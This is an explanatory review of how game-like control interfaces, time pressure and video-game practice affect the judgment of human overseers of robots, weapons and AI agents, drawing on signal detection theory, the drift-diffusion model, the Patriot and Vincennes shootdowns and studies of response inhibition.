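# Gamified interfaces and the quality of human judgment in supervising automated systems

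## What makes a control interface game-like, and how careful judgment is measured

A game-like interface is a working control screen that borrows the look or the controls of a video game. People use them to supervise drones, ground robots, weapons and, more recently, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Designers borrow from games because strategy games let one player direct dozens of units at once, and a person in charge of several machines faces much the same problem. The risk is that a screen designed for quick action may also make it easy to act before looking properly.

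One such screen was used in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels and caves to find hidden objects. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the contest, allowed each team a single human supervisor. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the console that the supervisor of NASA's team, CoSTAR, used in the final. A three-dimensional map showed the robots, usually four to six of them, with a small status card for each along the bottom. When a robot fell over, ran low on battery or needed help, its card flashed red. One click on the card took the supervisor to that robot, and another shortcut returned to the whole map. Meanwhile the robots sent in reports of possible finds, which the supervisor reviewed using keyboard shortcuts. The designers drew on real-time strategy games such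 as Age of Empires, StarCraft and Command & Conquer, in which players command whole armies without taking turns.

The quick controls meet a real need. For a rival team, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), switching between robots was the supervisor's main limitation. Each time he picked another robot he often had to request its map or sensor data and wait for them to arrive before he could set a new goal. Other designers save time by sending one command to many machines, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces one interface of this kind, modelled on WarCraft and StarCraft, back to 2006. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, took the idea much further. At US Army urban training sites one commander ran a swarm of 100 robots and completed the missions, although the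 commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. (A completed mission is a coarse measure. It leaves open how good the commander's single decisions were.)

The same arrangement is now used in war. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map and the system plans routes for a group of cargo drones. The operator switches between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

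Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The person who monitors the system and can stop or correct it is the overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge the overseer's work by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a fast or pleasant console is good only if it also helps the overseer reduce harm.

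### The screen, the score, the training and the player

A game such as StarCraft could influence control-room work in four ways, which people who argue about "gaming" at work often confuse. Designers can copy its map and hotkeys onto a working console, which makes the console game-like even if nobody keeps score. Managers can add points, ranks or challenges to the work. This is gamification, and it doesn't require a game-like console; a leaderboard beside a spreadsheet is enough. Instructors can have trainees play the game, or a simulator that resembles it, before they use the real console. Finally, operators may have played the game at home for years.

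The usual definition of gamification, from Deterding, Dixon and colleagues' *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (2011), is the use of game design elements in non-game contexts. Read literally, this definition would also cover CoSTAR's map. The narrower sense, adding points, ranks, rewards or challenges to a task that is not a game, is more useful here because it distinguishes scoring from the display.

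The distinction matters because each kind of study examines a different possible cause. Comparing experienced players with non-players does not isolate the effect of play, because the players may have differed from other people before they started playing. Training experiments measure the effects of practice that remain after play ends. Neither shows how a game-like screen affects people while they are using it. Testing that requires the same kind of people to do the same work on a game-like screen and on a plain one.

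### Five parts that can act on judgment

Even a single game-like screen combines several features, and CoSTAR's console shows most of them. Time was limited, with 30 minutes for set-up and then 30 to 60 for exploration. The controls were fast, and using them can become a habit with practice. The contest supplied a score by awarding points for finds, and DARPA limited the number of attempts to submit them. A map showed the robots and finds as objects. The alerts, the movement and the steady supply of reports to deal with provided stimulation.

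These features affect judgment in different ways. A clock reduces the time operators have to look. Controls make some responses easier than others, and a score penalizes some errors more heavily than others. Stimulation can hold attention or draw it away from what needs it. Pictures can make consequences feel remote, and they can also omit information. In the final run, for example, CoSTAR's supervisor went back to an older program for a while because the new interface did not show the risks the robots detected in the ground around them.

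So evidence on one part is not evidence on another. Lumsden, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of gamelike features and test location on cognitive test performance*, gave people a task in which they had to respond to some pictures and hold back for others. One version was plain, one added points, and one dressed the task up as a cowboy shoot-out. *Attrition from Web-Based Cognitive Testing*, a follow-up to that experiment, gives the outcome: people enjoyed the points version most and performed no worse on it, while they liked the story version less and did worse. A researcher who had tested only the points would have concluded that game features are harmless, and one who had tested only the story would have concluded the opposite. (The task was also so easy that accuracy sat near its maximum in every version, which could have hidden small differences.)

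The same features can also have different effects in different tasks. *Influence of game features on attention in adults* compared a standard attention test with a game version. When targets were rare, responses were slower and less accurate in the game version. When targets were frequent, the researchers found no difference, though they warn that their sample could have missed a small one. Overseers of reliable automation mostly look for rare targets, so the rare-target result is more relevant to their work.

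### Automation bias

Operators can be careless for reasons that have nothing to do with games. One is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people watched simple gauges while doing a tracking task and received automated advice. Of 40 people, 39 followed incorrect advice, even though there were signs that it was wrong and they could have checked it.

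The setting was gauges and a tracking task, with no strategy map or leaderboard. If users of a game-like console accept whatever the machine proposes, that is only weak evidence against the console, because people do the same with plain gauges. Stronger evidence would be that users accept *wrong* proposals more often on the game-like screen than on a plain one.

### Counting good and bad decisions

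That comparison requires a way to count correct and incorrect decisions. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers pick up cues that something is wrong until the evidence warrants stepping in. Each case is either harmful or harmless, and the overseer either stops it or lets it through, which gives four outcomes. A hit is a harmful case that the overseer stops, and a miss is a harmful case that gets through. A false alarm is a harmless case that the overseer stops. A correct rejection is a harmless case that goes ahead, so called because the overseer has rightly rejected the idea that something is wrong.

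The counts below are invented. An overseer reviews 200 actions that a machine proposes, 20 of them harmful, once at her own pace and once in a hurry.

| | Own pace | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (harmful, stopped) | 16 | 10 |
| Misses (harmful, allowed) | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms (harmless, stopped) | 9 | 3 |
| Correct rejections (harmless, allowed) | 171 | 177 |
| Median decision time | 40 seconds | 12 seconds |

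When she hurried, her misses rose from 4 to 10 but her false alarms fell by 6, so she made 13 errors each time and her overall accuracy is 93.5% in both columns. Overall accuracy is a poor measure whenever harmful cases are rare. Someone who allowed everything without reading it would score 90% here while missing every harmful case.

The two rates to watch are the hit rate, 16 out of 20 or 80% at her own pace, and the false-alarm rate, 9 out of 180 or 5%. In a hurry they fall to 50% and 1.7%. Both fell, which could mean that she got worse at telling harmful from harmless, or that she leaned further towards allowing things, or some of each. Signal detection theory separates the two. Its measure of discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), is

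d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. At her own pace d′ is 0.84 + 1.65 = 2.49, and in a hurry it is 0 + 2.13 = 2.13. So she did discriminate less well. Had she kept her d′ of 2.49 and merely leaned further towards allowing, with the same 3 false alarms, she would still have caught about 13 of the 20 harmful actions. The lean accounts for roughly half of the lost hits and poorer discrimination for the rest. That matters for anyone trying to repair the console, because a change in rewards or default answers may correct a lean, while poor discrimination calls for better information or more time to read it.

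Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose an operator reports 98% confidence in every action she allows. Working at her own pace, she allows 175 actions, of which 171 (97.7%) are harmless, so her confidence is about right. In a hurry, she allows 187. At 98% confidence she should expect about four of these to be harmful, but ten are. She is now overconfident, because her accuracy has fallen while her reported confidence has stayed the same.

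Decision time is the time between a case appearing and the person answering it. It is the easiest of these quantities to misread, because it can fall when manual work is removed, which doesn't make judgment worse. CoSTAR's supervisor needed roughly 90 seconds to review each reported find on the old system. Kaufmann and colleagues set a target of 15 seconds and report that keyboard shortcuts made it possible to meet. Much of the old time was spent clicking, zooming into images, checking positions in a second program and typing in coordinates by hand.

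Because each report now took less time to check, the designers lowered the software's confidence threshold for flagging a possible find. The supervisor could then check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. This gives the team a chance to find objects the software would otherwise have dropped, but it probably also gives the supervisor more false alarms, so the gain depends on how good a 15-second judgment is. Kaufmann and colleagues documented the speed-up well, measuring deployment times and how the supervisor used the screen. They do not report how many finds the supervisor wrongly accepted or rejected, so the effect of faster checking on care is unknown.

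### Hasty errors in shooting and in approving

Much of the research on games and quick decisions uses shooting tasks, but overseeing automated systems often consists of approving things. Hurrying causes opposite errors in these two kinds of task.

In a shooting task, the fast response is to fire, and firing too soon at someone harmless is a false alarm. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Cummings explains that their display did not show the rate at which a target's altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings from different moments and calculate the rate in their heads or on paper during combat.

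In an approval task, the fast response is to let the machine proceed, and a person who does so too soon lets something harmful through, which is a miss. The US Army's Patriot missile system worked this way in the 2003 Iraq war, when its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The weapon system had raised a false alarm, since it fired on friendly aircraft. But the overseer's job was to catch the computer's mistaken decisions to fire, so letting one stand was a miss. Whether an error is a miss or a false alarm therefore depends on the person's job, even when the outcome is the same.

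Approval tasks can also differ in the physical response they require. With a veto window like Patriot's, the machine goes ahead if the operator does nothing. With an approval request, an AI agent pauses until a person presses a key to allow an action or a plan. Training people to hold back a response might help with approval requests, but it might do harm with veto windows, because doing nothing lets a wrong action go ahead.

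Other pressures tend to make overseers miss errors. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a person who must approve every output, and does so routinely, provides no oversight.

A result from one kind of task therefore applies to the other only with further argument. Suppose an experiment found that practice with shooting games led people to fire at more harmless figures. Applied directly to an approval console, this would imply that overseers stop too many sound actions, which is the opposite of rubber-stamping. One could instead argue that practice and hurry favour whichever response comes most readily, and that on this console that response is "allow". That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption, and it would fail on a console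 where refusing took one key and approving took three. A loss of discrimination might carry over more easily, since someone who can no longer tell harmful from harmless will make mistakes whichever response they favour. Even then, the cues in the two tasks would have to be similar enough for the same weakness to appear in both.

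## Time pressure and how much evidence people gather

A hurried overseer may stop looking sooner, take in less from each second of looking, or lean towards an answer before the case appears. These causes need different remedies, but a count of errors alone cannot tell them apart. Psychologists separate them with the drift-diffusion model, which describes mathematically how people choose between two answers when the evidence is noisy. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, by Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, traces the model back to the Second World War, when the statisticians Barnard and Wald independently worked out a rule for sampling data only until the evidence is good enough.

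### Evidence, noise and a threshold

In a common laboratory test, a person watches a cloud of dots, most of which move at random while the rest drift together to the left or the right. The person has to report the direction of the drift. Someone who only glances at the dots can get the direction wrong, so watching longer helps.

The model treats the decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero, favouring neither answer, and moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, while random noise of strength s pushes it up and down. Each answer has a threshold, one at a distance z above zero and the other at the same distance below. The person answers as soon as the total reaches either threshold. It usually reaches the correct one first, but noise can carry it to the wrong one.

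The rate v is the amount of useful information a person extracts per second, and it depends on the display and the person's skill. The decision threshold z is the amount of evidence the person wants before committing to an answer. Someone who leans towards one answer beforehand starts closer to its threshold. Non-decision time is the time needed to see the display and press the key, and it is added to the time spent deciding.

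With an unbiased start, Bogacz and colleagues give two short formulas:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2vz/s²))

mean decision time = (z/v) · tanh(vz/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so a very cautious person's mean time is close to z/v, which is distance divided by speed.

If v and s are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, exp(3) is about 20.1, so the error rate is 1/21.1, or 4.7%, and the mean decision time is 1.5 × 0.905 = 1.36 seconds. Halving the threshold to 0.75 raises the error rate to 18.2% and cuts the mean decision time to 0.48 seconds. In this speed-accuracy trade-off, the person saves about two-thirds of the time but makes nearly four times as many errors, although she sees the same display and takes in information at the same rate.

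### What a score for volume rewards

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the person gains from it. The usual measure, also used in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018), is the number of correct answers per unit of time, including the wait before the next case. In the table, that wait is one second. The last column is scored at one point for a correct answer and minus ten for an error.

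| Threshold z | Errors | Decision time (seconds) | Correct answers per second | Points per second, errors cost ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | −4.50 |
| 0.4 | 31.0% | 0.15 | 0.60 | −2.09 |
| 0.75 | 18.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.68 |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2.1 | 1.5% | 2.04 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Halving the evidence threshold from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the number of correct answers per second from 0.40 to 0.55, so a score based on that rate rewards haste. The rate peaks at a threshold of about 0.4, where nearly a third of the answers are wrong. Even a person who guesses without looking gets more answers right per second than a person with a threshold of 1.5, because the guesser gets through more cases.

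Once each error costs ten points, the order reverses. The hasty worker's score drops to −0.68 per second while the careful one still earns 0.20, and the best threshold moves up to about 2.1. (This penalty treats misses and false alarms alike, which a real scoring rule need not do.)

The wait between cases also affects whether haste helps. If the wait is ten seconds instead of one, the careful worker gets about 5.0 answers right per minute and the hasty one 4.7, so being careful is better even without any penalty. Haste has the greatest advantage when the next case appears immediately, as it does on a console that refills its queue instantly, whether or not the console keeps score.

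### Fixed deadlines and poor displays

So far the person has chosen when to stop. Under a fixed deadline, she must give whichever answer the evidence favors when time runs out. Suppose every case gets exactly 1.36 seconds, the careful worker's average. By the formula Bogacz and colleagues give for this situation, the error rate is 12.2%, against 4.7% when she chose when to stop, even though the total time is the same. A person who chooses when to stop can finish early when the evidence is clear and use the time saved on cases where it wavers, but a uniform countdown prevents this.

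Poor information also increases errors, but unlike haste, it slows decisions. If the threshold stays at 1.5 but the display yields useful evidence at half the rate, so that v is 0.5, the error rate is 18.2%, the same as under haste, and the mean decision time is 1.91 seconds. To get back to 4.7%, she would have to double her threshold and spend an average of 5.43 seconds on each case, four times as long as with the better display.

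We therefore cannot tell from the error rate whether a person is hasty or badly informed. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, make the same point about research on police shooting, where taking in evidence slowly with a low threshold can lead to similar decisions as taking it in quickly with a high one. Decision times help to separate the two explanations, and so does the timing of errors. In an extended version of the model that Bogacz and colleagues describe, errors tend to be slower than correct answers when some cases are harder than others, and faster when people sometimes start out close to the wrong answer.

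If people using a game-like console answer faster and make more errors than people using a plain one, they may be reading the map well but stopping sooner. In that case, redrawing the map would be the wrong fix. The measure of discrimination, d′, is not enough on its own to tell whether the map or the shorter viewing time is responsible, because in this model d′ grows with the square root of viewing time. Someone who looks for a quarter as long has half the d′, even if she takes in as much information per second.

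### What speed did to threat judgments

In the first experiment of *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood (2023) had people judge threats with and without pressure to be fast, then fitted the drift-diffusion model to their answers. Under pressure, the decision threshold fell and non-decision time became shorter, but the rate at which people took in information and their starting bias did not change.

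When they hurried, these people acted on less evidence but processed it no worse. The lower threshold reduces accuracy, but they saved part of the time by seeing and pressing faster, which does not, at least in the model.

The unchanged bias matters for approval work because it does not support the idea that time pressure favours whichever response comes most readily. With the same starting point, a lower threshold should produce more errors of both kinds, with harmless people judged dangerous and dangerous people judged harmless. This pattern is easier to apply to other work than a bias towards shooting would be, unless the console makes one answer easier to give than the other.

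In the second experiment, on perception, Biggs and colleagues varied how long people saw each image, down to 30 milliseconds. People still judged the threat confidently, and their ratings hardly depended on how long they had looked. Thirty milliseconds may be enough to see what matters in such images, or people may form a firm impression whatever they have managed to see. The threat ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, because ratings can be consistent but wrong. Either way, confidence did not drop as viewing time shrank, so an overseer would be unwise to treat her confidence as a sign that she has looked long enough.

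Even when people rate threats consistently, their decisions may still vary. In *When the response does not match the threat*, Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony compared threat ratings with decisions to shoot and found that the ratings predicted the decisions poorly in ambiguous cases.

Time pressure is also distinct from other kinds of pressure, such as danger and mental load. In one study in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, participants deciding whether to shoot seemed to gather slightly more evidence in a dangerous setting than in a neutral one. Harman and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose working memory was busy shot more unarmed targets. A supervisor with six robots and a countdown faces both mental load and time pressure, but the experiment on speed isolates only time pressure.

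### The Patriot shootdowns

Outside the laboratory nobody can fit a threshold to a handful of events, but accident reports do record how long people had and what they could see. The two best-documented cases here are the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. (Cummings places them in a "2004 war with Iraq", but the official reports leave no doubt about the year.)

In the first incident, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired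 in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Cummings gives ten seconds for a veto, but the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The inquiry's summary also describes the crew as launching the missile, which sounds more like giving approval than failing to veto. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, allows 10 to 60 seconds for the officer's check. The inquiry is the better authority on how long the crew had in the Tornado case, though the ten seconds may hold for the system's automatic mode.

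Even a minute was too short, and the simple model only partly explains why. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have given them new evidence, which is more useful than another look at the same symbol. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

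The Army had settled that dilemma in training by teaching Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, while giving them little practice in spotting false alarms. In the model's terms, this is a low threshold and a starting point close to "hostile". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, describes the same culture and adds that training consisted largely of rote drills. Operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this.

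The soldiers also had poor evidence. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had loaded only one of the two identification codes available to it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on weapons from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have.

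The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would have been about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. The real outcome was not far from this, since Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

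With odds like these, a sensible overseer expects a friend at first and wants a good deal of evidence before concluding otherwise. The Defense Science Board found that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, which the crews did not face in 2003. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

A Patriot shot down the second aircraft, an American F/A-18, near Karbala on 2 April 2003. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* names the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, the system had misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

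Investigators and scholars disagree about where the main fault lay. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command stressed the Tornado's failed transponder. The British inquiry also listed Patriot's doctrine, training, rules and software. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who largely did what the Army had taught them. *Machine Failing* (2024) points to an earlier disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and argues that a better Army culture would probably not have been enough. These explanations can all be partly right, and none makes lack of time the sole cause. A longer wait would probably have corrected the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen, but it would not have supplied the missing identification codes or a wider picture of the airspace.

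### The missing rate on the Vincennes

The USS Vincennes is the clearer case of poor evidence, because its crew had to work out the airliner's rate of climb for themselves. The data were available, but each comparison took time and effort, which corresponds to a low v in the model. As the arithmetic above shows, when evidence comes in at half the rate, reaching the same accuracy takes four times as long, and the crew did not have that time.

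Cummings reports that investigators found nothing wrong with the ship's software or hardware and blamed an inadequate and overly complex display. The display did not show the rate of climb, so the crew had to compute it. *Machine Failing* groups this accident with the Patriot ones and again focuses on choices about software development, though it acknowledges that human error played a part.

Neither the Patriot nor the Vincennes case shows an effect of game design. Nobody compared these consoles with more or less game-like ones, and the recorded causes (missing codes, broad criteria, a missing rate, a doctrine of early fire) do not come from video games. The accidents do show that the designer of any fast console must allow time for new evidence to arrive and present evidence in a form people can use in the time available.

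### Decisions that take minutes

The drift-diffusion model became well regarded through studies of quick choices, such as judging moving dots, that people typically finish within a second or two. It assumes two possible answers and evidence that arrives at a steady average rate, so looking longer helps because random errors cancel out. The basic model also does not represent cancelling a response already under way, the ability that training people to withhold fire is meant to strengthen.

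Reading a plan that an AI agent proposes differs from judging dots because the evidence comes in separate pieces and the reader decides where to look for it. Suppose a plan has 40 steps and a single harmful one, equally likely to be anywhere. A reader who stops after 20 steps has a 50% chance of never seeing the harmful one, however carefully she reads those 20. She may also need to open a file or ask the agent a question, and she can't use a formula for dots to work out how long to spend on that.

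The trade-off between speed and evidence also applies to people overseeing automated systems, since a person who stops earlier sees less, but the particular numbers from studies of threat judgments can't be carried over. A finding that pressure lowers the threshold for judging threats makes it reasonable to suspect that overseers under pressure read less of a plan. Measuring how much less they read, and how many harmful steps they miss as a result, requires timing them as they read plans.

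## Practice in games and simulators: faster responses and the ability to stop

People who play shooting games spend hundreds of hours practising how to fire first. If that practice also weakened their ability to hold fire, a supervisory console that trained similar habits could be dangerous. Researchers need to measure speed and stopping separately, because someone can get faster without getting worse at stopping.

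### Restraint and cancellation

Psychologists use two short computer tasks to study how people withhold or cancel responses. In a go/no-go task, people press a key when one kind of picture appears and do nothing when another kind appears. They can tell from the start of each trial whether to respond, so the task measures restraint. In a stop-signal task, every trial begins with a cue to respond. On some trials, a signal follows a fraction of a second later, and people must cancel a response they have already begun. This ability is called inhibitory control, although some researchers also use the term for restraint.

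*Control in Response Inhibition* sets out the usual account of the stop-signal task, in which a process that leads to the response races against a process that stops it. If the stop process finishes first, the person does not respond.

Researchers can't time a successful stop directly, because a person who stops presses nothing, so they work it out from the race between responding and stopping. Suppose the signal comes 250 milliseconds after the picture and a woman fails to stop on half of those trials. Then half her ordinary responses must be fast enough to beat the stop process. If half of them take less than 520 milliseconds, the stop process must finish about 520 milliseconds after the picture, which makes her stopping time about 270 milliseconds. To keep failures near half, the program moves the signal earlier after each failure and later after each success.

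### Shooter players compared with other people

In *Shoot at First Sight!* (2017), Deleuze, Christiaens and colleagues gave 81 male gamers a task that mixed no-go trials with stop-signal trials. Twenty-five preferred first-person shooters, 36 preferred battle-arena games such as League of Legends, in which teams combine planning with fighting, and 20 preferred online role-playing games such as World of Warcraft.

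In *Action Video Gaming and Cognitive Control*, Steenbergen, Sellaro and colleagues (2015) compared 18 people who played shooters for at least five hours a week with 18 who played action games for an hour a week or less. At a stop signal, participants had to stop their response and make a different one. A tone told them which one to make, either at the same time as the stop signal or 300 milliseconds later.

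| | Groups compared | Ordinary response (milliseconds) | Stopping time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleuze and colleagues | 25 shooter players, 36 battle-arena players | 364 against 525 | 292 against 250 |
| Steenbergen and colleagues | 18 shooter players, 18 non-players | 551 against 623 | 274 against 280 |

The shooter players responded faster in both experiments, but the results for stopping were inconsistent. Deleuze and colleagues found that shooter players took 42 milliseconds longer to stop than battle-arena players, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Shooter players also failed to stop on 73% of stop trials, against 59% for battle-arena players. The groups did not differ in restraint, but participants made errors on only around 3% of the trials that tested it, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

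Steenbergen and colleagues found almost no difference in stopping time (p = .96). In *Action video gaming and cognitive control* (2013), Colzato, van den Wildenberg and colleagues had also found that shooter players were no better or worse at stopping than non-players, although their working memory was better.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Deleuze and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no non-players, so they cannot show that shooter players are worse at stopping than people in general. Battle-arena players may be unusually good at stopping. The 32-millisecond difference in stopping time between shooter players and role-playing gamers was not statistically significant.

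Steenbergen and colleagues tested too few people to rule out a moderate deficit among players. Their standard errors imply a 95% interval from players stopping roughly 50 milliseconds faster than non-players to roughly 38 milliseconds slower. The slower end is close to the gap that Deleuze and colleagues found.

The larger gap also calls for caution because estimates of stopping time are less trustworthy when the failure rate is far from half, and here it was 73%. The program was supposed to time the stop signal so that each person had an even chance of stopping, but it mostly did not. For a man who responds in 364 milliseconds and needs 292 to stop, the signal would have to come about 70 milliseconds after the arrow he is responding to. The speed difference is uncertain too, because the battle-arena players' average times had a standard deviation of 243 milliseconds, against 44 for the shooter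 players. Some battle-arena players may have been waiting for the stop signal, despite instructions not to.

A study closer to the use of weapons also found faster responses without a loss of accuracy. Participants did the task used in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, deciding whether to shoot a figure who may or may not be dangerous. The researchers expected habitual players of violent games to respond faster and to shoot by mistake more often. Habitual play was associated with faster responses but not with error rates.

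Players have done worse on other tests of mental control. *Shooting Your Accuracy in the Foot?* reviews a study by Kowal, Toth and colleagues in which action-game players were faster than non-players but made more errors. One of the tests was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells. The players may have had a lower decision threshold, which would make them hastier but no worse at cancelling a response.

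### Why faster people fail to stop more often

Even if game practice leaves stopping time alone, faster responses can produce more failures to stop. Suppose a signal to hold fire always arrives 300 milliseconds after the cue to shoot. On Steenbergen and colleagues' averages, a non-player needs 280 milliseconds to stop, so her stop process finishes at 580 milliseconds, in time to catch her usual response at 623. A player's stop process finishes slightly earlier, at 574, but his usual response has already gone out at 551. He fires and she doesn't, although he stops as quickly as she does. (Times vary from trial to trial, so in practice he would fail somewhat more than half the time and she somewhat less.)

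The laboratory program largely masks this drawback because it adjusts the delay to suit each person. Outside the laboratory, a civilian raises his hands or a corrected identification reaches the screen regardless of how fast the operator responds. Finding no loss of inhibition therefore doesn't rule out extra mistakes. The speed of Deleuze and colleagues' shooter players may also explain part of the 73% failure rate.

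In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, the figure does not change from dangerous to harmless after it appears, so responding faster does not have this particular disadvantage. That would fit the paper's finding of different reaction times and similar error rates. To find out whether fast players are more dangerous when a situation changes, researchers would need to send everyone the stop signal at the same moment and count the failures to stop.

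### Whether games cause the difference

These comparisons cannot show that playing games changed anyone. People with fast reactions win more often at shooters and may keep playing for that reason. Steenbergen and colleagues raise the possibility that people with better mental control are drawn to games. They matched their groups on age, sex and fluid intelligence, which rules out only those differences as explanations. Their players also spent far more time than the non-players on strategy and other games, so even a real effect of gaming might not come from shooters.

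Players in the 2015 study may also have tried harder to live up to their reputation, because participants knew the study was about video games. Colzato and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2013 by recruiting people without telling them why, and they also found no difference in stopping.

Deleuze and colleagues' data give little support to the idea that shooter games weaken the ability to stop. If they did, people who played more should generally stop worse, but weekly hours of play did not correlate significantly with any of the measures of speed or stopping. The shooter players spent about 10 hours a week on their favourite kind of game, and the battle-arena players spent nearly 17. However, weekly hours are a poor measure of years of practice, and the men reported hours only for their favourite genre.

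Training experiments deal with self-selection by having non-players take up a game. According to *Prêt-à-Jouer*, an overview of research with commercial games, non-players who trained on a fast shooter improved on several tests of attention, while those who trained on a simple puzzle game did not. In *Enhancing Cognition with Video Games*, which compared several games, only training on an action game improved people's ability to ignore irrelevant things on the screen. Ignoring a distraction is a different skill from cancelling a response, so neither result shows whether shooters affect stopping.

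Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show a similar pattern. *Prêt-à-Jouer* reports that the benefits they find are most reliable in perception and in directing attention, while the effects on mental control depend on the ability tested and the game played.

Several comparisons found that gamers switch between tasks more easily than non-gamers. But Klaffehn and colleagues (2018) cite a pooled estimate for training experiments of only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.45. The interval is consistent with a moderate benefit from training, but gamers could also have been faster and better at switching before they started playing.

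*Shooting Your Accuracy in the Foot?* also describes an experiment on short-term effects, in which Wang and colleagues found that an hour of an action game lowered accuracy on a version of the Stroop task, compared with an hour of a calmer game. An operator who plays a shooter during a break might be less careful for a while afterwards, even if years of play have done no lasting harm.

### Stopping ability and unintended casualties

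The evidence linking the ability to stop to wrongful shooting is better than the evidence linking games to that ability. In *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, Biggs and Pettijohn (2022) gave people go/no-go and stop-signal tasks, then put them through existing military training scenarios with realistic weapons. The participants were 62 active-duty Navy personnel, according to *Shooting the Wrong Person*, Tactical Science's summary of the experiment.

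Biggs and Pettijohn reduced the test scores to five underlying abilities, including stopping ability and response speed. Participants with better stopping ability shot fewer people they should not have shot, and those with faster responses fired more lethal rounds. Both relationships held after the researchers accounted for marksmanship and how much each participant fired.

The relationship with stopping was modest. Someone one standard deviation better at stopping inflicted about 0.3 standard deviations fewer unintended casualties (β = −.295, p = .01), so most of the variation between people had other sources. Tactical Science concludes that speed and stopping are separate mechanisms, and that a person can get faster without becoming more likely to shoot the wrong person. That is plausible, but some of the separation comes from Biggs and Pettijohn's statistical method, which is usually set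 up to produce components that do not overlap. A fast person with an average stopping time can also still lose the race between responding and stopping.

*Examining cognition in action*, a study of active-duty US Army infantry, reports a similar result. The soldiers did a drill in augmented reality, which adds computer-generated figures to the real surroundings, and roughly 20–30% of the time they shot when they should not have. Those who did worse on a laboratory task that required them to withhold occasional responses made more of these errors. Both studies are correlational. They suggest that a stopping test could help identify people at higher risk, whether or not training can improve stopping.

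Practice with a weapon or a game seems to have little effect on decisions about whether to shoot. In *Measuring Lethal Force Performance in the Lab*, Blacker, Pettijohn and colleagues (2021) had people with different amounts of experience shoot in both a video game and a military-grade simulator. They measured shooting accuracy by the hit rate and decisions by the false-alarm rate, which is how often people shot someone they should have spared. Firearms experts shot more accurately than novices in the military simulator, and experienced gamers shot more accurately in the video game, but neither kind of experience affected the false-alarm rate.

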